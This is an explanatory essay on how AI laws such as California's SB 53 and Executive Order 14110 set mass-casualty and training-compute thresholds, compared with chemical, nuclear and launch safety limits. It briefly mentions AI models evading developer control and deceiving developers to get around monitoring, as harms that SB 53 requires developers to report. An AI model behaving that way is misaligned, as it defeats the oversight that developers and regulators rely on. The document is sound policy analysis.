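# Mass-Casualty Capability Thresholds as Legal Triggers for AI Regulation

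## What a mass-casualty trigger consists of

A mass-casualty trigger is a legal provision that places duties on an AI developer when one of its models could contribute to deaths or injuries on a large scale. It applies to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models and which most US laws define by the computing power used to train them. California enacted such a provision in SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. The European Union's AI Act overlaps substantially with these laws but does not specify a number of victims. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine bills, codes and voluntary commitments. It finds broad agreement on what developers must do, such as writing and publishing a safety plan, but much less on which models to cover and how large a catastrophe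 has to be to count.

All of these rules have to rely on forecasts. With most products, a regulator can count injuries and then tighten the rules. But if legislators want to prevent, say, an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, a rule that waits for the first case comes too late to protect the first victims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defends acting on forecasts, pointing out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon go off to know that it would do enormous damage. The comparison is limited, because physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, whereas the report itself notes that experts who look at the same evidence on AI-enabled attacks put large-scale harm anywhere from months to decades away.

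Legislators turn a forecast into a rule by setting thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a comparison between some quantity and a fixed value, with more scrutiny for whoever exceeds that value. Under US banking law, for example, the Federal Reserve supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets more strictly than smaller banks. A bank's assets are listed on its balance sheet, but nobody can look up how many people a new AI model might help to kill, so a mass-casualty trigger needs more parts than a banking rule does.

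### The parts of a trigger

SB 53 packs most of the parts into its definition of "catastrophic risk". Going by the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, they are:

1. The harm threshold, which is the amount of death, injury or damage that the law names. SB 53 puts it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
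2. The causal link, or how far the model must contribute to that harm. In SB 53 it must "materially contribute".
3. The required likelihood. SB 53 asks for a "foreseeable and material risk".
4. The coverage threshold, a measurable test that decides which models or companies the law applies to. For SB 53 the main test is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.
5. The duty that follows. Under SB 53 the largest developers must, among other things, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

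The wording around the number in the harm threshold matters as much as the number itself. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that seriously injures sixty people and kills nobody exceeds the threshold. It also counts each incident separately, so a model that contributed to one death in each of a hundred unconnected incidents would not meet the threshold.

The harm must also come about in one of three listed ways. The first is that the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The second is that, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is that it evades the control of its developer or user, which the literature calls loss of control. A dosing error in hospital software that killed sixty patients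 would probably fall outside all three.

A trigger includes a causal link because almost any tool contributes a little to almost any crime. For weapons, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other resources available. SB 53 includes a version of this idea in its exceptions, which disregard information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the same baseline but call it marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

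Drafters can require a tighter or looser link between the model and the attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of company policies, quotes one developer whose thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model that cuts a trained chemist's work on a weapon from a year to a month would, on most readings, materially contribute to the result, but it would not uniquely enable it, since the chemist would have finished the weapon without the model.

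The drafting is vague about likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and other industries put numbers on both. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A similar AI rule would set a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. "Foreseeable and material" contains no such number. Sixty deaths would exceed a 50-person threshold whether a model had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of causing them, though the expected toll is 6 deaths in the first case and 0.00006 in the second. Someone has to decide which of those risks is "material" without any guidance from the 50-person figure.

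The vagueness arises because nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the lack of reliable estimates among the reasons why companies rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting such thresholds mostly ask whether a capability could lead to mass harm and pay less attention to how probable that is. The resulting thresholds can be too strict, because the people who would misuse a model may have no access to it, or society may have improved its defences in the meantime. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk estimates to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capabilities.

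### Why the coverage test is usually about computing power

The first three elements describe a danger. A law also needs a coverage threshold so that companies can tell whether it applies to them. This threshold is usually based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten.

Compute is easy to measure and serves as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several layers of proxies tend to drift away from their purpose. A developer who wants to stay outside the law's scope also has a reason to lower the compute figure without reducing the danger.

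Legislators still use training compute, mostly because a developer can estimate it from its budget before training starts. A developer can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and its effect on the world only after release. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a quantity can be known its determination time, and it limits what a law can require. For example, a rule about the choice of training data does little good if a company learns only after release that the rule applied to it.

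They add two more practical tests: whether people agree on how to measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does fairly well on both, since there are accepted methods for counting operations and data centre operators can see some of what their customers run. An earlier AI law in New York showed the need for outside checks. It left companies to judge whether it covered them, and a study that Bommasani and colleagues cite found widespread "null compliance", where companies could conclude that they were out of scope.

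Other measures also have defects. A threshold based on staff numbers would exclude some of the most important AI developers, which employ few people compared with big businesses, and would include large firms in other industries that are only trying the technology out. Direct tests of dangerous ability come closest to the purpose of these laws, but there is still no agreement on which tests to trust. Bommasani and colleagues accept compute only as a first filter that is easy to apply. Koessler and colleagues agree, and would use capability thresholds to decide on safeguards.

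### Five duties, and why they need different lines

The right place for a threshold depends on what a developer who crosses it must do. These laws and proposals contain five kinds of duties: publishing a safety plan, testing or auditing a model, reporting an incident, paying for harm, and stopping a model.

A plan has to be in place before anything goes wrong, so a company must be able to tell early, and without dispute, whether it is required to publish one. A threshold based on compute or annual revenue is enough for this. Publishing a plan takes little effort, so if the threshold covers a harmless model, the only burden is some paperwork.

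A crude threshold does more damage when it triggers expensive duties such as testing and audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, notes that small startups unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on launching a product. It also notes that a threshold based on general ability can miss dangerous models, because a model trained on certain kinds of data can be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. It suggests that any of several criteria could trigger an audit, one based on general capability and the others on specific risks.

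A mass-casualty threshold is of little use for incident reports, because the authorities will already know about an event that has killed more than 50 people. SB 53 therefore uses a different threshold for this duty. In the text that AGORA reproduces, one death or bodily injury is enough if it results from a loss of control or from the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

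*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) examined SB 53 and the EU AI Act and found that both mostly require harm before a report is due, which may be too late. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has been helping a user with a biological weapon. The developer can see the conversation but not what the user did next, so it may have no harm to report. The paper proposes that developers raise the alarm earlier when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and its result.

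Bommasani and colleagues found that trivial reports have overwhelmed reporting systems in other fields, and they advise starting from a tightly defined set of harms. A narrow list of reportable events can still include events in which nobody has been hurt yet.

Liability rules, by contrast, apply after the event, when a court can count the victims and no longer needs to ask how likely the harm was. Most of the argument is then about what caused the harm. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a model bill from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability, so a developer would pay for catastrophic harm whether or not it was careless. A one-page summary of the bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical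 infrastructure. A high threshold makes some sense for such a severe rule, but it treats victims unequally. If an accident killed 90 people and met none of the other conditions, their families would be left with ordinary law, under which they would usually have to prove fault.

The most serious consequence a trigger can have is a blocking order, an official or court order that prevents a company from releasing a model or anyone from using it. A draft bill by the AI company Anthropic, the subject of TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would reserve such orders for models that threaten harm on roughly the scale in SB 53. Nearly the same casualty figure can therefore trigger a duty to publish a document under one text and a ban under another. Because a ban is so much more serious, it has to require stronger proof of likelihood and causation.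 Training compute cannot supply that proof. Koessler and colleagues say it is too poor a proxy for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead.

### Two errors

A coverage threshold can go wrong by including models that are harmless or by missing models that are dangerous.

A studio might train a model on a vast archive of film to generate scenes in any style. Video takes a great deal of computing, so the training run could pass 10^26 operations. If the law counted the model as general-purpose, the studio would have to assess the biological weapons risk of a system that cannot answer a question about chemistry. Such errors become more common as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow by a larger amount each year.

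A four-person company could take a mid-sized model that is free to download and train it further on virology data (fine-tuning), with total compute far below the threshold. Even if the finished model could guide a biology student through work that used to require an expert, no duty would apply to anyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four known routes to frontier capabilities below a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computing power when the model runs instead of when it is trained. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, he warned in a message quoted by CSIS that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones the bill covered.

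Moving a single numerical threshold reduces one error, covering too many models or too few, but increases the other. Adding a second test gives drafters more flexibility, but the effect depends heavily on whether a model must meet both tests or only one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates this with two drafts of SB 1047. One draft covered a model if it passed the compute threshold or could be expected to perform as well as models that did, which guarded against missing dangerous models. The final draft covered a model only if it passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded models that were cheaper to train.

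In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Later, the metric stopped tracking what mattered, and *Legal Considerations* judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Bommasani and colleagues want AI laws to provide for replacing the metric as well as changing the threshold.

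## Casualty thresholds in nuclear, chemical and space law

Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear material and rocket launches have used mass-casualty thresholds for decades. Some rules set the threshold by weight, in tonnes or kilograms of a dangerous material. Others cap the expected casualties from an activity, or the frequency of accidents above a certain size. Inspectors can easily check the weight of a material, although it is only loosely related to deaths. The frequency of deadly accidents is much closer to what the public worries about, but it has to be estimated.

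### Amounts of material

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) applies to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. It is usually called Seveso III, after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. For most substances, it sets a smaller quantity that puts a site in the lower tier and a larger one that puts it in the upper tier. These are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 20 and 100 tonnes for bromine. Inspectors must visit lower-tier sites at least every three years and upper-tier sites at least every year, according to Parltrack's summary of the law, *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*.

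A company might try to stay out of scope by keeping a little less than the limit of several substances. To prevent this, the Directive has an addition rule: divide the amount of each substance by its qualifying quantity, then add up the results. If the total is 1 or more, the site is covered. Take a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 10 tonnes of bromine, each below its own lower-tier quantity. The sum is 6/10 + 10/20 = 1.1, which puts the site in the lower tier. Against the upper-tier quantities the sum is only 6/25 + 10/100 = 0.34. If the site expanded to 20 tonnes of chlorine and 30 of bromine, that second sum would rise to 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the site would move to the upper tier. (Operators do the addition separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. Chlorine and bromine are both toxic, so they go into the same sum.)

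None of these quantities is a number of deaths. The Directive uses tonnes as a proxy, as AI law uses training compute, but it adjusts the tonnage for how dangerous the material is, which a single compute threshold does not do for models. It lists ammonium nitrate four times, with lower-tier quantities from 5,000 tonnes down to 10 tonnes depending on the grade, so a tonne of the most tightly controlled grade counts 500 times as much as a tonne of the least controlled one.

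According to a draft set of questions and answers from the European Commission, the Directive has no exemption for sites that exceed a tonnage threshold only briefly.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a unit called the significant quantity. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For low-enriched uranium, the kind in most reactor fuel, a significant quantity is 75 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, which is the amount in 1,500 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5%.

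The IAEA uses the significant quantity to set goals for its inspections, and a country can lawfully hold many times that amount. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, points out that the figure is not the minimum needed for a bomb, although people often describe it that way. A cautious, approximate number is good enough for deciding how closely to look at something, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

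### Expected casualties

US launch law limits expected harm directly. Under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an operator may launch a rocket only if the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public is no more than 0.0001. The operator calculates this number by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the casualties it would cause, then adding the results. A rocket exactly at the limit would cause an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. Each individual's chance of becoming a casualty must also not exceed one in a million per launch.

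The 0.0001 limit covers falling debris, toxic releases and blast together. Koessler and colleagues report that the industry used to have a separate limit of 0.00003 for each of these, and that combining them in 2016 left the total about the same. A numerical limit therefore means little without a list of the scenarios it covers. All else equal, a limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter than one that also covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

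Expected casualties are an average, so they don't show how large an accident could be. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties and a one-in-10,000 chance of a single casualty both come to 0.0001. The launch rules therefore contain an extra requirement for high-consequence events. An operator can meet it with a system for aborting the flight, by demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. That last calculation assumes that the failure has already happened, so the likelihood of failure doesn't affect the result. Capability thresholds for AI also mostly ignore likelihood.

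### Frequency and severity together

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considers both how many people an accident could kill and how often it is likely to happen. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. SB 53 also uses a figure of 50 people but, like the other state laws, doesn't specify a probability.

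HSE developed its criterion with FN-curves, which plot F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people, against N. A chemical site might have three possible accidents, which kill 5 people (with a frequency of 1 in 500 a year), 60 people (1 in 10,000) and 200 people (1 in 50,000). At N = 50, F includes both of the larger accidents, so it is 0.0001 + 0.00002 = 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300 a year, which is within HSE's limit. The curve can never rise as N increases, because an accident that kills 200 people also kills at least 50.

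The criterion fixes only one point on the graph. A regulator has to draw a line through that point to get limits for other death tolls, and the slope of the line is a value judgement. If accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, accidents with 500 or more deaths become intolerable above a frequency of 1 in 50,000 a year. A steeper line would treat one accident with 500 deaths as worse than ten accidents with 50 deaths each.

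The figure of one in 5,000 came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames. After studies of the island's industrial installations, Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged that it was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE based its criteria on that level of risk. It calls them guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and says they apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

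Casualty thresholds have limited legal force even for chemical plants. HSE distinguishes individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies, from the societal concern that an accident with many victims would cause. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers the British regulations that implement Seveso, describes a policy of not enforcing improvements where the risk is purely societal, although operators should make affordable ones voluntarily. ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable", is the standard HSE applies to risks between the intolerable and the negligible.

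### A worked example

Suppose terrorists have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of carrying out an attack that kills 60 people, and the release of an AI model raises that chance to 4 in 10,000. The increase of 3 in 10,000 adds 0.0003 × 60 = 0.018 expected deaths a year, or about one death every 56 years. Measured in expected deaths, the harm looks small, less than that of a single serious traffic accident.

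HSE's criterion gives a different result. Its limit is 1 in 5,000, or 2 in 10,000, so the risk was half the limit before the release and is twice the limit after it. HSE would call that risk intolerable if the source were a chemical plant. The launch rules look stricter still, because 0.018 expected casualties is 180 times what they allow, although their limit applies to each launch and the example covers a whole year.

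The answer changes if three developers each release a model that adds 1 in 10,000. None of the additions reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000, yet the total is again 4 in 10,000. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the absolute increase that a model causes. But they warn that if companies include the expected effects of their competitors' models in the baseline, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers already use different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' current ones. The total risk could then climb without any single release appearing to add much.

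Applying HSE's limit to AI is also hard to justify, because the limit was meant for one site and the people who live around it. Attackers could use a widely available AI model in any country. The Canvey Island decision provides no basis for determining whether a risk spread across the world deserves a stricter or a looser limit.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe how a risk threshold could help to set a capability threshold. A regulator or company would first choose the risk threshold, which is the most risk it is willing to accept. It would then model the steps that lead from a capability to harm. It could use this risk model to look for the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the risk threshold, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety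 goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements.

The invented attack's original chance of 1 in 10,000 could come from one serious attempt every 100 years and a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds. If HSE's limit is the risk threshold, the success rate can rise to 2% before the risk reaches it. The capability threshold is then the level of help that doubles an attacker's chance of success. A company could test for that by having volunteers attempt harmless versions of the laboratory work with and without the model. If the model raised the success rate from 1% to 4%, the safeguards would have to remove two thirds of the increase to bring the rate down to 2%.

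This approach puts different dangers on the same scale. A company that sets its thresholds for biology and hacking separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an expensive model ready to sell, that the risk was acceptable all along. But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

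Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, but those limits vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the transport of dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator could therefore find a precedent for almost any limit between these two.

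*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should set the limit through a democratic process. Its illustrative limit is a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which is 500 times the frequency in HSE's criterion, though for a different harm. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, also calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates and reports that no major jurisdiction has yet taken that step.

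### No accident record, and attackers who adapt

The most serious objection is still the lack of reliable probabilities, which is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Ordinary safety limits rely heavily on experience. The launch rules, for example, require an operator's analysis to be statistically valid and its results to be at least as cautious as those from previous mishaps, tests or other valid benchmarks. An AI developer has no comparable record of mass-casualty attacks to check its figures against.

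Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that an absence of biological weapons attacks puts an upper bound on the risk. The bound is very loose. If the yearly chance of an attack were constant at one in ten, 30 years without one would happen only about 4% of the time, so 30 quiet years are decent evidence that the chance is lower. Showing with similar confidence that it is below one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 quiet years.

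Murray and colleagues try to fill the gap with structured expert judgement. Their method splits a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts first estimate these numbers for a world with little or no AI, then estimate how each would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability). They give a range with every estimate, and a simulation draws repeatedly from the ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

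The result can be a statement such as "a model with this score brings a 90% chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion", which links capability to risk as Koessler and colleagues asked. Murray and colleagues also describe Righetti's estimate of how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

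This improves on leaving likelihood out, because critics can see and dispute each number, but it does not make the numbers reliable. Murray and colleagues tested the method mostly on cybercrime, which at least has a history of attacks, and they acknowledge that data on harm from AI is too scarce to validate the method properly. The companion work on hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), says that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

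Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts lack probabilities for catastrophes and cannot even list the catastrophes they would need to assess. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They base this on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate losses from an invented car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. The exercise is a precedent only for estimating cost, because the government does not ask insurers how likely the attack is.

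Attackers who adapt create a further problem. Unlike an accidental chlorine leak, a terrorist attack may be aimed at the weakest point in a safety system. If a model refuses to help with one weapon, an attacker may switch to another weapon or another model. A better model may also lead people to attempt attacks they would not otherwise have tried. In the worked example, a model that doubled the number of attempts would bring the risk up to HSE's limit even if the success rate stayed at 1%. Tests with volunteers would miss this effect because they measure how well people do at a task, not how many would attempt it.

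The estimates may also be wrong in the same direction at every step. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent, but up to 50% of the time when one underlying skill decides all five. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence.

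One possible remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks for setting AI risk thresholds because they can represent dependent steps and analysts can update them as evidence arrives. But as Jackson and colleagues point out, a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show defenders reacting to attackers who then react in turn.

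Jackson and colleagues add that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, including the work of criminals, it gets harder to observe the baseline, which is what attackers would achieve without AI. Researchers may then have to rely on experiments with recruited participants to estimate uplift.

These replies support using risk estimates to compare dangers and find the assumptions that matter most more strongly than they support writing one in 5,000 into an AI law. HSE itself says that when estimates are uncertain, decision-makers may need to focus more on the consequences of an accident than on its likelihood. It also says that society rejects some risks, however improbable, because the consequences are too extreme. A regulator who followed that advice could restrict a model able to help kill thousands without first settling whether the yearly chance was 1 in 2,500 or 1 in 25,000. As Koessler and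 colleagues warned, this would also restrict some models that no attacker would ever have used.

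## Executive Order 14110 and the 10^26 computing threshold

The US government lacked reliable probabilities, so it based its first duties for large AI models on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but state legislators have kept the 10^26 threshold.

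### What the order required

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. A company that was training a model above the threshold, or planning to, had to tell the government and describe how it protected the model's weights from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order gave officials no power to block a model that did badly on these tests.

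Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, at which a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The order targeted general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. SB 53 later used a similar list, but the order set no threshold for the amount or likelihood of harm.

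Executive Order 14110 contains no calculation connecting 10^26 operations to the dangers it describes. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the figure applied only until then. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 but never completed it. The argument for 10^26 is that it exempted existing models but would probably cover the next generation. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

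The order doesn't explain the biological figure either. The likely reason is that models of proteins and genomes were far smaller than chatbots, so a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted all of them.

Legislators and regulators then reused the placeholder threshold of 10^26. California's legislature used it in SB 1047 in 2024, and the Biden administration used it in a January 2025 export rule for model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. California's SB 53 adopted the same threshold in September 2025, as did New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote to follow SB 53 closely. SB 53 did not include the 10^23 threshold for biological models.

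### How to count to 10^26

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

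Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under. For Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the figure Meta published.

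Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward the number of operations. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, training it on the same data would take about 10^25 operations.

A second method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26. Chips never run at full speed for long, and at 40% of full speed the training run would take two and a half years. Newer chips are several times faster, but a run of this size still needs a large data centre.

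Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then improve it through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The order didn't specify whether computing used in these later stages counted toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training, and because the later stages usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). They also note that other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and each would have to recalculate the total if fine-tuning counted.

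The second reason is weaker now than it was. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, counts computing power from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model in California. Under Heim and Koessler's method, it would be well below the threshold.

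SB 53 also addresses the concern about companies that fine-tune someone else's model. To be a "frontier developer", a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A startup that uses 10^22 operations to adapt a very large model doesn't qualify.

### The argument over a first filter

Heim and Koessler think compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look. It can be measured in advance and is hard to game. If a threshold were based on test scores, a developer could adjust its model to do worse on that one test and lose very little. But a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker and presumably less dangerous model.

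Training costs also rise with compute. A training run of 10^26 operations costs an estimated $70 million, and one of 10^25 about $7 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. Universities and small startups could rarely afford either.

They admit that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and they add loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a step between compute and ability. Compute is then loosely linked to loss, loss to ability, and ability to risk. Some abilities appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and a few have got worse as models grew. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

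Heim and Koessler, like Bommasani and colleagues, would use compute only as a first filter, for light duties such as notifying the government and testing the model. They point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full ecological risk assessment. Executive Order 14110 mostly fits this pattern, since the duties it imposed were reporting and sharing test results.

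Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and ability is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will soon select the wrong models. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model less than a year older with 22 times as many parameters. She also noted that better data, fine-tuning and extra computing at run time improve a model without adding much to its training compute.

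The Falcon example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the formula, that is 7 × 10^23 operations for the small model and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. The small model still performed better with about a fifth of the compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose. A filter that only decides who must report can tolerate a good deal of error. They also distinguish better algorithms from evasion. A company that discovers a more efficient method hasn't cheated, and the regulator can adjust the threshold as methods improve. Another reply is that a company with a better method will usually apply it to its largest training run too, so the biggest models at any given time would remain the most capable, even if a small model this year outperformed last year's biggest.

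Hooker suggested replacing the fixed number with a percentile, so that the rule would cover, for example, the top few per cent of each year's models. The threshold would then rise or fall with the industry. But a company wouldn't know whether the law covered its model until it knew what everyone else had trained that year, and the main attraction of a compute threshold is that companies can know this in advance.

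Both sides expected the threshold to need changing, but they disagreed about how quickly. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), also warned that numerical thresholds, such as those for training compute, are especially likely to become obsolete.

### Sixfold a year

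Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. It is difficult to measure because models soon get nearly full marks on any benchmark, which then can't be used to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took a harder one, B's results allow a comparison of A with C. The method doesn't assume in advance that ability rises with time or compute. The paper estimates from the scores that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

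At that rate, a threshold quickly becomes outdated. The table starts with a model that needs 10^26 operations to train, uses Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million, and assumes that chips don't get cheaper.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $12 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |

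At a sixfold reduction per year, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 216 (6 × 6 × 6) in three years, and slightly more than three years have passed since Biden signed the order. A developer that stays just below 10^26 operations today can therefore build a model that would have taken about 2 × 10^28 operations in 2023.

The exact rate matters a lot. An earlier study by Ho and others, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, three years would bring a 23-fold reduction, to about 4 × 10^24 operations and $3 million.

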